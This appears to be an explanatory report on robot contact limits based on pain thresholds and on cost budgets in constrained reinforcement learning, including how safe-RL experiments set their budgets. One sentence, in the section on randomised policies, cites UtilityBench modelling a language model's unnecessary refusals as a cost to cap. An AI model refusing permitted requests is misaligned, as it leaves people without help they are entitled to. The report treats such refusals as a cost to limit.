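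A contact exactly at a 75th-percentile limit hurts three people in four, because their pain thresholds are below it. If the Fraunhofer pressures are right, the true share is higher. In the Fraunhofer data, the 75th percentile for the abdomen is 40 newtons per square centimetre, and almost everyone would feel pain at the limit of 140. The estimated force limits don't correspond to a chosen percentile, because they don't come from a set of measured thresholds.

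An invented example shows how much depends on the percentile. Behrens and colleagues found that a log-logistic distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of high values, fitted most of their data best. The force at which a share q of people feel pain is then

F = m × (q / (1 − q))^(1/k)

where m is the median threshold and k is a shape parameter, which is larger when people are more alike. Suppose that the median is 100 newtons and k is 3. For the 75th percentile, q / (1 − q) is 3, and its cube root is about 1.44, so the limit is about 144 newtons. For the 5th percentile, q / (1 − q) is 1/19, and the limit is about 37 newtons.

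Under the 144-newton limit, a person whose pain threshold is at the 5th percentile could receive almost four times the force that starts to hurt her. The committee would have to cut the limit by about three-quarters to spare 95 per cent of people any pain.

Behrens and colleagues used the 75th percentile for their own proposed limits because ISO/TS 15066 does. One can defend the choice by arguing that the pain is slight and that contacts should be rare, since DGUV tells designers to keep them to a minimum. But the choice is hard to reconcile with a rule that contact must not go beyond the onset of pain, because a contact at the limit does so for everyone except the least sensitive quarter of people.

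The value at a given percentile also depends on who is in the group. Behrens and colleagues calculated their limits for a workforce that is 70 per cent male, and noted that women make up less than 30 per cent of workers in European manufacturing. Where women have lower pain thresholds than men, contact at the 75th percentile for this mixed group would hurt more than three-quarters of the women.

Percentiles are also easy to mislabel. Melia and colleagues published the Mainz results in a journal in 2019, with a table of 80th percentiles. Behrens and colleagues noticed that these values were identical to the 90th percentiles in the original 2014 Mainz report, and concluded that the journal's label was apparently wrong. If so, a limit taken from that table would hurt nine people in ten, rather than eight. The error cannot have affected ISO/TS 15066, which came out three years before the article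 and lists the 2014 report as its source.

### How a force limit becomes a robot speed

A robot's programmer sets speeds and stopping thresholds, so somebody has to translate the limit in newtons. The spring model from the pendulum tests gives a first estimate. If a robot with moving mass m hits a body part of stiffness c that cannot recoil, the peak force is v√(mc). The highest permissible speed is therefore

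v = F / √(mc)

A hypothetical robot has a moving mass of 10 kilograms, and BGIA's stiffness for the hand is 75 newtons per millimetre. With a limit of 250 newtons, the robot may move at up to about 0.29 metres per second if the hand is trapped. If the hand weighs half a kilogram and is free to recoil, the mass in the formula falls to about 0.48 kilograms and the permissible speed rises to about 1.3 metres per second. Designers can therefore allow much higher speeds by leaving enough room around the robot that it cannot trap a hand.

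In both cases, speed is proportional to force, so moving from the 75th to the 5th percentile in the earlier example would also cut the robot's speed by about three-quarters. Behrens told The Robot Report that the industry currently relies on programmers and designers to choose speeds that keep collisions below the thresholds. He hoped robots would eventually calculate their own maximum speeds.

The formula leaves out the robot's controls, which may take a moment to detect the contact and stop the arm. DGUV therefore asks for measurements unless there is already enough experience with the forces involved. The tester uses a device that stands in for the body, with a spring, a rubber pad and sensors for force and pressure. The spring's stiffness is 150 newtons per millimetre for the forehead and 10 for the abdomen. The tester fixes the device in place and runs the robot into it. Only speed and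 force limits that qualify as safety functions may be active during the test, because the others could fail.

The robot system fails if either the force or the pressure is too high. The integrator, the company that sets up the robot at the workplace, then usually lowers the robot's speed and force settings. If the pressure is still too high, the design has to change, for instance to include larger contact surfaces, padding or a softer gripper. According to DGUV, the deciding factor is usually the pressure from the edges of tools and workpieces on a trapped hand or forearm.

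A spring that is stiffer or softer than the body part produces a different peak force in the same collision. IFA's *Conversion Table for Biomechanical Limit Values* (2022) corrects for this by comparing energies. The calculation starts from the robot's detection threshold, D, which is the force at which the robot notices the contact. It finds the energy, E, that the body part absorbs while the force rises from D to the limit. The limit for the test device is the force at which a device of stiffness k has absorbed the same energy:

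F(device) = √(D² + 2kE)

Suppose a spot on the body has a stiffness of 40 newtons per millimetre and a limit of 200 newtons, and the robot detects contact at 50 newtons. Between detection and the limit, the body part absorbs (200² − 50²) / (2 × 40), or about 469 millijoules. A test spring of 75 newtons per millimetre and its rubber pad together act like a single spring of about 48 newtons per millimetre. When they absorb the same energy, the force rises to about 218 newtons, so the tester may accept a reading up to that value. These figures are invented, and IFA's table uses curves from the Fraunhofer tests instead of a constant stiffness.

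In IFA's example, the robot might hit a worker's hands or arms. The integrator has already reduced the robot's speed and set the detection threshold to 50 newtons. The table's lowest limits for the hand are those for the back of the hand, 250 newtons and 205 newtons per square centimetre, measured on a device with a 75-newton-per-millimetre spring. The limits for the arm are 150 newtons and 145 newtons per square centimetre, measured with a 25-newton-per-millimetre spring. If any reading is too high, the integrator can lower the speed and measure again until all four values are within the limits. The final speed goes into the risk assessment.

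The 250 and 150 newtons match the 75th percentiles that the Fraunhofer team measured for impacts on the back of the weaker hand and the inside of the elbow. So the German insurers' conversion tool already uses the newer research, but their 2017 guide still allows a blow of 280 newtons to any part of the hand.

ISO cannot simply replace the old limits, partly because the test devices would have to change too. Behrens and Zimmermann (2021), in *Determination of Biomechanical Corridors for the Evaluation of Mechanical Hazards*, point out that the spring stiffnesses in ISO/TS 15066 came from the same unverified literature survey as the limits. They warn that tests with new limits and old springs would give wrong results and could endanger workers. Their replacement for the old stiffnesses groups the body into five stiffness classes and accepts an error of up to 25 per cent.

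Advice on how many springs to use also differs. DGUV found in 2017 that changing the spring barely altered the force readings, and it allows testers to use only the 75-newton-per-millimetre spring if the robot cannot reach the head or neck. IFA recommends at least two measurements, one with a hard device and one with a soft one, because the conversion table does not account for how the robot's control system behaves.

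### Should the limit be pain or injury?

*Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) raises the question of whether safety should mean preventing only injury or also pain and discomfort. Behrens and colleagues expect pain limits to make robots slow, and they ask whether the extra caution justifies the lost productivity. Early studies suggest that bruising or swelling begins at roughly three times the force that causes pain. In the spring model, force is proportional to speed, so a limit based on bruising or swelling instead of pain would let the robot in the invented trapped-hand example move at about 0.87 metres per second instead of 0.29.

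Behrens and colleagues called for a discussion about including slightly more severe harms, such as the onset of injury, in future standards, but they did not propose switching to injury limits outright. Their scientific objection to pain limits is that emotions can shift a person's pain threshold, so the measure isn't fully objective. But they think pain limits will most likely keep robots from injuring people.

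There is much less evidence on mild injury than on pain. Behrens and Elkmann describe a pilot study, supported by the robot maker KUKA and the car maker Daimler, with groups of 14, 4 and 3 people. A pendulum struck volunteers on the upper arm, forearm or back of the hand, a little harder each time, until a bruise or swelling appeared. Volunteers had more than a week between blows, which helps to explain why such studies are small. The researchers found that examining the skin by eye missed some injuries and that MRI scans were more reliable.

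Their presentation includes the unexplained observation that pain thresholds exceed injury thresholds, which complicates the case for the factor of three. Behrens and colleagues later wrote the opposite. The observation may be a wording mistake, or it could mean that scans showed tissue damage before the volunteers felt pain. In that case, even a pain limit would not reliably prevent injury. Settling this would require larger studies with scans.

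Basing limits on injury instead of pain would also make the percentile harder to defend. Contact at the 75th percentile of pain onset causes slight, brief pain in three people in four, whereas the same percentile of injury onset would mean bruises or swelling for that many people. A committee would probably have to choose a much lower percentile, and robots would lose some of the speed gained from the switch.

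Some researchers have looked for a practical test of acceptable pain. In *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds in Physical Contact*, Han and colleagues described pain onset as a level at which a person would use the robot again without any changes to it. This ties the limit to what workers will tolerate, although the volunteers were judging a laboratory probe, with no job at stake.

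KAN, the German commission that represents occupational safety interests in standards work, had a different objection. It argued in its newsletter that standards should classify harm by the physical load that causes it, not by pain, which is an effect (KANBrief, 2014). Limits in newtons are stated as physical loads, but someone still has to choose which effect they should prevent. KAN's proposal therefore changes how a standard states the limit without settling the dispute.

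### Whom the standard covers

ISO 10218-2:2025 applies to industrial workplaces where the people near the robot are working adults and the public has restricted access or none. ISO's *Robotics* (2025) excludes, among other things, medical and healthcare robots, aids for people with disabilities, household products, service robots that the public can approach, and any setting open to the public or to non-working adults. This scope roughly fits the evidence, since the volunteers were healthy adults of working age.

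The limits do not fit every worker. BGIA's 2009 guide required anyone working beside such a robot to be healthy, as judged by the company doctor. DGUV's 2017 guide asks manufacturers to provide information for a workplace risk assessment that considers possible contacts together with the operator's health. The employer of a worker who takes blood thinners therefore has to judge whether the usual limits are low enough. The Mainz data don't cover such workers, because the researchers excluded them from the tests.

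ISO noted in 2016 that the safety principles in ISO/TS 15066 could be useful for other kinds of robots. Principles such as rounding edges and limiting speed apply easily to a robot in a care home, but the force limits do not, because a frail resident may be injured at much lower forces than a healthy worker.

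## What a cost budget means in the theory of constrained decision processes

The robot contact limits apply to each contact separately. In reinforcement learning, harm usually builds up over many decisions, and researchers most often limit the total with a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP).

### The formal definition

In formal terms, a CMDP consists of states (the situations the agent can be in), actions, the reward and cost of each step, and transition probabilities, which give the chance that an action in one state leads to each possible next state. If J_r(π) is the expected total reward of a policy π and J_c(π) is its expected total cost, the problem is to

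maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d.

The expectation averages over the agent's random choices, the random results of its actions and the episode's starting situation. If half of all homes are cluttered, a household robot could therefore meet a budget of 25 with an average cost of 50 in cluttered homes and none in tidy ones. The best policy can also depend on the mix of starting situations, as the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) shows with a two-state example. Without a budget, some policy is always best from every starting situation.

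Many versions, including the one in *SHAPO* (2026), also discount future rewards and costs, multiplying those at step t by γ^t, where γ is slightly below 1. This keeps the totals finite even if the run never ends. With γ = 0.99, a collision 100 steps from now adds about 0.37 to the total cost instead of 1. Discounting is mathematically convenient, but a designer who discounts harm is also deciding that later harm matters less.

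### Limits from network contracts

The standard reference is Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. According to its publisher, Routledge, the book is about a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput. The controller optimises one objective and keeps the others within limits.

Many of those limits came from telecommunications. ATM networks, for example, carried voice, video and data together. Altman explains in *Applications of Markov Decision Processes in Communication Networks* that a user's contract could guarantee bounds on delays and lost data as long as the user's traffic stayed within agreed rates. In *Optimal Wavelength Sharing Policies in OBS Networks Subject to QoS Constraints*, Yang and Rouskas (2007) maximised the throughput of an optical network under absolute limits on the loss rate of each guaranteed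 class of traffic. In an early use of reinforcement learning in the field, *Optimizing admission control while ensuring quality of service in multimedia networks*, Brown, Tong and Singh trained a system to maximise revenue under a service rule that forbade certain states.

In these problems, the engineer could take the limit d from a contract. Limiting an average also made sense, because someone who sends millions of packets of data mostly cares about the share that gets lost. For a robot that might hit someone, it isn't obvious that a contract could supply the limit or that an average is a sensible thing to limit.

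### How a budget turns into a price

To solve a CMDP, theorists usually fold the budget into the objective. They define the Lagrangian,

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d),

where λ is zero or more. A policy loses λ for each unit of cost above the budget and gains λ for each unit below it. Since λd is the same for every policy, maximising L for a fixed λ is ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward of r − λc at each step. In other words, λ is a penalty weight.

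For any policy within the budget, L is at least as high as the reward, so the highest L that any policy can reach is an upper bound on the best reward within the budget. Each λ gives a different bound, and in a CMDP the lowest of these bounds equals the best reward within the budget, a result called strong duality. The λ that gives the lowest bound is the shadow price, the reward gained by loosening the budget by one unit.

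Suppose a delivery robot has only two policies. The fast one earns a reward of 10 at an expected cost of 40, and the slow one earns 6 at an expected cost of 10. The fast policy exceeds a budget of 25, while the slow one leaves 15 units unused. If the robot instead picks the fast policy with probability p at the start of each episode, and the slow one otherwise, its expected cost is 10 + 30p and its expected reward is 6 + 4p. The highest p that fits the budget is one half, so an even mix is best, with an expected reward of 8.

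The Lagrangian gives the same answer. For a given λ, the fast policy scores 10 − 40λ + 25λ, or 10 − 15λ, and the slow one scores 6 + 15λ. The upper bound is the larger of these two scores. It is lowest where they are equal, at λ = 4/30 (about 0.13), where it is 8.

The shadow price is therefore 4/30. One more unit of budget lets the robot raise p by 1/30, which raises its reward by 4/30. *CLAUSE* (2025) states the general rule that the slope of the best reward, as a function of the budget, equals the optimal λ. If there are several budgets, each has its own λ.

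The Lagrange multiplier predicts the reward gained per unit of extra budget, but only for small changes. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that it is zero when the limit does not bind, because loosening the limit slightly then changes nothing. In the example, this happens once the budget exceeds 40 and the robot can always use the fast policy. For larger changes, *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) proves that the gain from loosening a limit is at most the size of the change times the multiplier at the stricter limit. Raising the robot's budget from 25 to 55 could therefore gain at most 4, and it gains 2 because budget above 40 has no effect.

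### Why the right penalty weight doesn't pick out the right policy

In the example, a designer can't replace the budget with a fixed penalty weight equal to the shadow price. At a weight of 0.13, the fast policy scores 10 − 5.2 = 4.8 and the slow one 6 − 1.3 = 4.7, so the agent always drives fast. At 0.14, the scores are 4.4 and 4.6, so the agent always drives slowly. This small change in the weight cuts the average cost from 40 to 10. Only a weight of exactly 4/30 makes the agent indifferent between the two policies, and even then the penalty doesn't determine how often it chooses each one.

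At a weight of exactly 4/30, both policies and every mix of them score about 4.67. Training with this weight could produce the even mix, but it could just as well produce the fast policy, which exceeds the budget. You also can't work out the budget from the weight, because the shadow price is 4/30 for every budget between 10 and 40.

*ReLOAD* (2023) calls this mistake the "scalarization fallacy". It arises because an ordinary decision problem always has a best policy that never randomises, but the best policy in a CMDP may need to randomise. If the budget is close to one of the extremes, a policy that never randomises is nearly right. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* compares the problem to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob plays all three moves at random with equal probability, Alice wins equally often whatever she does, so she can't work out her own strategy from his. But if she always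 plays rock, Bob can change his strategy and beat her.

The failure doesn't depend on having only two policies. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent that moves between a base and two sites. It has to spend at least a third of its time at each site and as much of the rest as possible at the base. Choosing between its two available moves with equal probability at every step solves the problem. If the researcher instead pays the agent 1 for each step at the base and a fixed amount for each step at a site, there are three possible outcomes:

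- If both sites pay less than 1, the agent spends half its time at the base, which is the most it can, and at least one site gets less than a third.
- If one site pays more than 1 and more than the other, the agent stays there forever.
- If everything pays 1, all policies are equally good.

Under a cost budget, a policy that randomises can do much better than one that doesn't. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives an example in which an operator may replace an engine in at most 20 per cent of time steps, after discounting. The best policy that doesn't randomise earns 3.45. A policy that has a probability of about 0.41 of replacing a high-mileage engine uses the whole budget and earns 4.67. *UtilityBench* (2026) shows that a cap on a language model's expected number of unnecessary refusals is equivalent to a fixed penalty per refusal, but the model may have to randomise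 to meet the cap exactly.

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* warns that randomising is often hard to defend, because people want a machine's decisions to be reproducible and explainable. An operator would struggle to tell an injured pedestrian that the robot had chosen its speed at random. However, checking whether any policy without randomness meets a set of budgets is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

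Many algorithms adjust λ as they run, raising it when the cost exceeds d and lowering it when the cost is below d. In the delivery example, λ would move back and forth across 4/30, and the robot would switch between fast and slow. When Calvo-Fullana and colleagues ran such a method on their problem, the agent met the requirement on average over time but never settled on the right policy. They therefore keep updating λ after training, so that it tracks how far the agent has fallen short of the requirement.

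A researcher who stops training and deploys the latest policy could end up with the fast one. People exposed to the robot during training don't benefit from the average either. Müller, Alatur and colleagues point out in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* that the usual guarantees let extra caution in one round offset a violation in another, so they cover only the final mixture of policies and not the learning process.

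### What an average hides

Even when the robot mixes its policies correctly, half of its episodes have a cost of 40, over the budget of 25. The table compares this mix with two other policies that also meet the budget exactly.

| | 25 in every episode | 10 or 40, equally often | 2,500 once in a hundred episodes, otherwise 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Chance of exceeding 25 | 0 | 50% | 1% |
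| Average over the worst 5% of episodes | 25 | 40 | 500 |
| Worst episode | 25 | 40 | 2,500 |

A probability limit caps the chance that the total cost C of an episode exceeds a chosen level:

P(C > d) ≤ δ.

With d = 25 and δ = 5 per cent, the policy with the rare disaster meets the limit and the one that alternates between 10 and 40 does not. This limit restricts how often an episode exceeds the budget but not by how much, so in the Lagrangian an episode that overspends by 1 receives the same penalty as one that overspends by 2,475. The shadow price has a different unit, the reward gained per unit of extra probability. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) trains agents to work under several budgets, limiting the chance of overspending each one and giving each its own λ.

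A tail limit takes the size of the overrun into account. It caps the average cost over the worst share of episodes, which is called the conditional value at risk, or CVaR. If the limit is 50 for the worst 5 per cent, the alternating policy passes, but the policy with the rare disaster fails because its worst five episodes in a hundred have an average cost of 500. With a share of 100 per cent, the tail limit is a limit on the ordinary average, and as the share shrinks, it approaches a limit on the worst case.

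*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) connects these limits by penalising only the runs that exceed the budget. The designer's choice of penalty can make the problem equivalent to one with a tail limit or a probability limit. An infinite penalty rules out every run that exceeds the budget, while a large enough finite penalty guarantees at least that the average across runs stays within it.

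These limits let the designer protect people from rare disasters, but each needs a number besides d, either the permitted probability or the share of episodes in the tail. Choosing that number is another value judgement the designer has to make.

### Limits on every step

For some harms, even a limit on the whole episode is too loose, because a single bad action is enough to cause them. A per-step limit caps the cost of each action. The designer can apply it to the action's expected cost or to the cost that actually occurs.

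Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026), in *Safety by Design*, study the difference with a model of drug dosing. A patient arrives, the algorithm sees some test results and chooses a dose, and the patient's response has a benefit and a toxicity. A higher dose makes the toxicity both larger on average and less predictable. They require that the toxicity of each treatment, C_t, stays below a threshold τ with high probability:

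P(C_t ≤ τ) ≥ 1 − δ.

To guarantee this, the algorithm keeps the dose low enough that

g × (m + κ√(2 ln(1/δ))) ≤ τ.

Here g is the dose strength on a scale from 0 to 1, m is the patient's expected toxicity at full dose, and κ measures how widely the toxicity can vary. Suppose m and τ are both 50 and κ is 20. A limit on expected toxicity allows the full dose, although about half of such patients would then exceed the threshold if the variation is symmetric. If δ is 5 per cent, the bracket is about 99, so the dose can be at most about 0.51. If δ is 1 per cent, the dose can be at most about 0.45.

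The guarantee applies to each patient separately. At δ = 5 per cent, about five patients in a hundred could still exceed the threshold, though the formula is conservative and the true number is likely to be lower.

A designer can divide a budget for the whole episode into limits for each step. The method in Tomashevskiy's *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides the remaining budget by the number of remaining steps and blocks any action whose cost exceeds the result. With a budget of 25 for 1,000 steps, the first limit is 0.025. If the agent has used 20 by the halfway point, the limit falls to 5/500, or 0.01. The method tightens the limit further in dense or changing traffic.

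Dividing a budget like this can change its meaning. If every unsafe step has a cost of 1, a limit of 0.025 forbids all of them at first. But if the agent incurs no cost, all 25 units remain near the end, and the basic formula would allow about two dozen unsafe steps in a row just before the episode finishes. The division works better with graded costs, such as Tomashevskiy's, which rise as a car gets too close to other vehicles. In four simulated driving tasks, adding his filter to a driving policy reduced the average collision rate from 0.082 to 0.007. This comparison doesn't show whether a divided budget works better than a fixed limit on each step.

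Randomness makes a budget harder to track. One obvious method is to subtract each cost from the budget and allow only actions that can keep the expected future cost within the remainder. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) explains that this guarantees safety only if nothing is random. Suppose an agent has 10 units left and takes a zero-cost action that leads, with equal probability, to a state where the lowest possible expected cost is 2 or to one where it is 16. The average is 9, so the method allows the action. But if the agent reaches the second state, it still has only 10 units, and its expected cost is at least 16.

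Their solution adjusts the remaining budget for luck. The agent had 1 unit to spare, so it continues with a budget of 3 in the lucky case and 17 in the unlucky one (ignoring discounting). The average is still 10, so the expected cost stays within the original budget, and the agent can always continue within its adjusted budget. But whoever is near the robot on an unlucky run may suffer more harm than the original budget suggests.

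### What has to be true for the theory to apply

At a minimum, some policy must be able to meet the budget. In the delivery example, no policy can meet a budget of 9. The lowest achievable cost also depends on the environment. In a grid-world test by Brahmanage and Kumar, no policy could stay within the budget once the agent's movements became too unreliable. Per-step limits have a stricter requirement. Tomashevskiy's guarantee assumes that the agent has a fallback action within the limit in every situation, which may not be true of a car that is already too close to the one in front.

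Many theorems also assume a strictly safe policy, meaning one whose cost is below the budget. At a budget of exactly 10, the delivery robot has no such policy. Its only option is to drive slowly, which is the best choice at every penalty weight above 4/30, so there is no single shadow price.

The amount of room matters even more while the agent is still learning. In *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism*, Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024) require the expected cost to stay within the budget in every episode, starting with the first. They assume that the agent knows a strictly safe policy and its cost, because otherwise it could hardly act safely before it has learned anything. Their upper bound on the reward lost during learning is inversely proportional to the gap between the budget and the cost of that policy. If the delivery robot starts with its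 slow policy, the gap is 15 for a budget of 25 and 1 for a budget of 11. The stricter budget makes the bound fifteen times as large, though the actual loss may be smaller than the bound.

### Pricing a budget without justifying it

All of these results take the budget d as an input, so none of them can show that the budget is right. Yu and colleagues start from a budget, Brahmanage and Kumar include one in their definition of the problem, and Dragazis and Pacchiano leave δ to the user and treat τ as prescribed.

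A designer might try to choose d by comparing the shadow price with the value of avoiding harm. If avoiding a unit of harm is worth more than 4/30 of a unit of reward, the robot should always drive slowly, which amounts to a budget of 10. If it is worth less, the robot should always drive fast, which a budget of 40 allows. A budget of 25 is optimal only if avoiding a unit of harm is worth exactly 4/30, and even then it is no better than any other budget between 10 and 40. A designer who chooses 25 therefore needs another reason, such as a contract, a law or evidence that harm below that level does not matter.

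The comparison also requires a value for the harm, which the shadow price does not measure. That price, 4/30, is what the robot's owner gives up to avoid one unit of cost, and it would be the same whether that unit stood for a scratched vase or a bruised arm.

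## How safe reinforcement learning experiments set their cost budgets

The theory of constrained decision processes takes the cost budget d as given, so experimenters have to choose it themselves. They usually pick a value that makes a good test for their algorithms, rather than one based on how much harm is acceptable.

### Circles, apples and bombs

In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots on two tasks. In one, the robot earned reward for running in a circle wider than the safe area. In the other, it had to collect apples and avoid bombs. Each step in an unsafe state incurred a cost of 1.

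An experiment that tests whether an algorithm enforces a cost budget needs a budget that an agent trained only for reward would exceed. Otherwise, an agent could stay within the budget even if the algorithm did nothing to enforce it. Achiam and colleagues trained a reward-only agent to check that it exceeded the budget.

In most of the tasks, the algorithm also had a safety margin because it limited the cost plus a predicted probability that the robot would soon enter an unsafe state. This made the limit stricter than it looked and almost completely offset the algorithm's approximation errors.

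The same experiments show how sensitive training can be to a fixed penalty weight. On the circle task, a four-legged robot trained with a weight of 1 incurred massive costs, while one trained with a weight of 5 avoided costs but never learned to earn any reward.

### Twenty-five unsafe steps in Safety Gym

Two years later, Ray and colleagues set the cost budget d to 25 in every constrained run on Safety Gym. They list the value among their training settings and give no reason for it.

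The experiments merge all kinds of harm into a single yes-or-no signal, so a robot that hits a vase while standing in a danger zone gets a cost of only 1 for that step. The 25 units are therefore 25 steps in which some harm occurred, not 25 collisions or injuries.

Ray and colleagues used the same limit of 25 for 18 tasks that varied widely in difficulty. They compared each algorithm's reward with that of PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores costs. The better of their two methods with an adjustable penalty weight earned about 51 per cent as much as PPO on the nine tasks with fewer hazards, but only 15 per cent on the nine with more. With the four-legged robot, it earned about 5 per cent. The limit was therefore fairly mild in some tasks and very restrictive in others, at least for the algorithms of 2019.

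The limit of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000 also allows the simpler robots 250,000 unsafe steps over their 10 million steps of training. It allows 2.5 million for the four-legged robot, which trained ten times as long. The report's abstract says that robots working with people "should never cause injury to the humans while exploring", so the budget can't be that requirement expressed as a number.

Later researchers kept the limit of 25. *Safety Modulation*, by Zhang and Guo (2025), uses it on six Safety Gym tasks and says that Ray and colleagues recommended it. Ray and colleagues recommended a way of evaluating algorithms, but they used the limit of 25 without recommending it. In *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022), the trained robots' average costs on four Safety Gym tasks lie between 22.7 and 26.0, which is consistent with a limit of 25.

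Newer benchmarks cover more kinds of harm. *CRAX* (2026) assigns costs for hitting obstacles, speeding, rising too high, touching the ground with the wrong limb and leaving the permitted area. Some costs are yes-or-no signals, while the height cost grows with the distance above the threshold, so a unit of cost means different things in different tasks. Users can adjust the limit, which *CRAX* presents as a way to make a task easier or harder.

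### Budgets matched to the difficulty of the task

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, by Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), gives an explicit reason for its budgets. Its six tasks come from a successor to Safety Gym introduced in *Safety-Gymnasium*, by Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023). Three tasks reward a simulated body for running forward and add a cost of 1 for each step above a speed limit. The other three are navigation tasks in which a robot has to reach a goal, push a box to a goal or press the right button, and each collision adds a cost of 1.

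Li and colleagues set higher budgets for harder tasks and call this standard practice. They argue that a single budget for all tasks would make the simple tasks meaningless if it were loose and the complex tasks infeasible if it were tight. To check this, they repeated the experiments with a budget of 20 for every task. The table gives their results for an agent trained on the true costs.

| Task | Budget chosen for the task | Reward under that budget (cost) | Reward under a budget of 20 (cost) |
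|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (running) | 5 | 2,619 (4.8) | 2,803 (20.8) |
| Walker2d (running) | 5 | 3,057 (4.9) | 3,075 (19.5) |
| Humanoid (running) | 5 | 5,876 (5.0) | 6,248 (19.7) |
| Goal | 20 | 23.5 (20.7) | 23.5 (20.7) |
| Push | 35 | 4.77 (36.2) | 1.81 (19.8) |
| Button | 40 | 8.96 (38.3) | 2.62 (18.5) |

On Push and Button, the stricter budget cut the reward by 62 and 71 per cent respectively. Li and colleagues say that the rewards of all methods fell to near zero, so the test could no longer tell them apart. But the agent met the budget of 20 on both tasks, so the limit was feasible, though it greatly reduced the reward.

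In the running tasks, by contrast, raising the budget from 5 to 20 led the robots to break the speed limit about four times as often for only 0.6 to 7 per cent more reward. Someone who cared about the speeding would keep the budget at 5 or try a lower one.

Matching budgets to difficulty means allowing the most collisions where they are hardest to avoid. The robot contact limits don't depend on difficulty, because a hand starts to hurt at the same force whether the robot's job is easy or hard. It can be legitimate to consider how hard harm is to avoid, and British law lets employers weigh the cost of further precautions, but only when the risk is below an upper limit. These experiments set no such limit.

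### Budgets that start loose

Some researchers change the budget during training. Zhang and Guo start at twice the final limit and lower it steadily over the first 50 rounds of training:

d′ = (2 − e/50) × d,

where e is the number of the round. With d = 25, the budget is 50 at the start, 37.5 after 25 rounds and 25 from round 50 onwards. Each round has 30,000 steps, so the budget is loose for 1.5 million of the 10 million steps.

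They use the schedule because the agent predicts future costs poorly early in training, so a strict limit would punish harmless actions, and because the agent needs to explore before it settles on a way of doing the task. Without the schedule, the agent earned much less reward early on in an easier task, and in a harder one its rewards were lower and varied more between runs.

*Efficient Exploration Using Extra Safety Budget in Constrained Policy Optimization*, by Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023), illustrates the second reason with a robot that has to get past obstacles. If the robot tries to avoid collisions from the start, it may settle on a long detour, whereas if it ignores them at first, it can find the direct route and then learn to steer around the obstacles. Their algorithm adds an extra budget that shrinks towards zero during training.

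Ma, Ji and Gao (2024) object in *Adversarial Constrained Policy Optimization* that designing such a schedule takes expert knowledge of the task. Their algorithm takes the desired limit as an input and sets the intermediate budgets itself. It starts with a large budget and maximizes reward within it. It then holds that reward fixed, reduces the cost as far as possible, and uses the resulting cost as the next budget. If the process stalls above the desired limit, the algorithm tightens the budget by a fraction of the gap and starts again.

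A loose initial limit makes sense in a simulator, where unsafe steps hurt nobody. Over its first 50 rounds, Zhang and Guo's schedule allows about 19,000 more unsafe steps than a constant limit of 25 would. For a robot that learns among people, the same schedule would expose the people it meets first to the most harm. Ma and colleagues accept some violations during training and require only the final policy to meet the limit.

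Two algorithms can meet the same final limit but cause different amounts of harm during training. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* compares a method called Simmer with one that adjusts the penalty weight by feedback. Both ended with costs close to 25 on the four tasks, but Simmer's average cost per step over all of training was 22 to 30 per cent lower. A budget for the finished policy doesn't limit harm during training, so training in the real world would need a second budget.

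### Policies that accept any budget

An ordinary constrained agent learns to meet one budget and must be retrained for a new one. Brahmanage and Kumar avoid this by letting the agent observe its remaining budget, which limits the actions it can take.

The method estimates the lowest possible future cost of each action without using the reward or a particular budget, so the same trained agent can work under many budgets. The agent learns from recorded data instead of by trial and error. One test uses the tracks of real ships in the Singapore Strait, where an agent could not be allowed to learn from its own collisions.

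With such a policy, the operator can choose the budget instead of the researcher. A port could, for example, tighten the limit in fog without retraining the system. The operator could also try several budgets in simulation to see how much time would be lost under each, but would still have to decide which trade-off to accept.

### Budgets in centimetres and kelvin-hours

Budgets are easier to judge when they have a physical unit. According to Ma and colleagues, one advantage of constrained learning is that a designer can give costs and budgets a clear physical meaning, which is hard to do with a reward.

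*Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh, 2026) presents an algorithm that picks one of several ready-made controllers to steer a machine on each run. In the first test, a simulated drone must rise to one metre. Fast controllers follow the planned path well but overshoot the target height, while slow ones overshoot less but follow the path less closely. The budget limits the average overshoot to 1.75 centimetres.

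In the second test, the algorithm picks a daily heating and cooling schedule for a simulated building. The cost is discomfort in kelvin-hours, the number of degrees outside 21 to 25.5 °C multiplied by the hours spent there. The budget is an average of 10 kelvin-hours a day, which a room would reach by being two degrees too cold for five hours.

Pandit and colleagues then varied the budgets. The penalty weight in the table is the budget's shadow price. The loss is the drone's tracking error or the building's energy use, rescaled.

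| Test | Budget (average) | Penalty weight λ | Lowest loss within the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | 2 cm | 0.11 | 0.116 |
| Drone | 1.75 cm | 1.16 | 0.125 |
| Drone | 0.5 cm | 6.04 | 0.292 |
| Building | 30 kelvin-hours a day | 0.10 | 0.055 |
| Building | 10 kelvin-hours a day | 0.31 | 0.099 |
| Building | 2 kelvin-hours a day | 0.34 | 0.127 |

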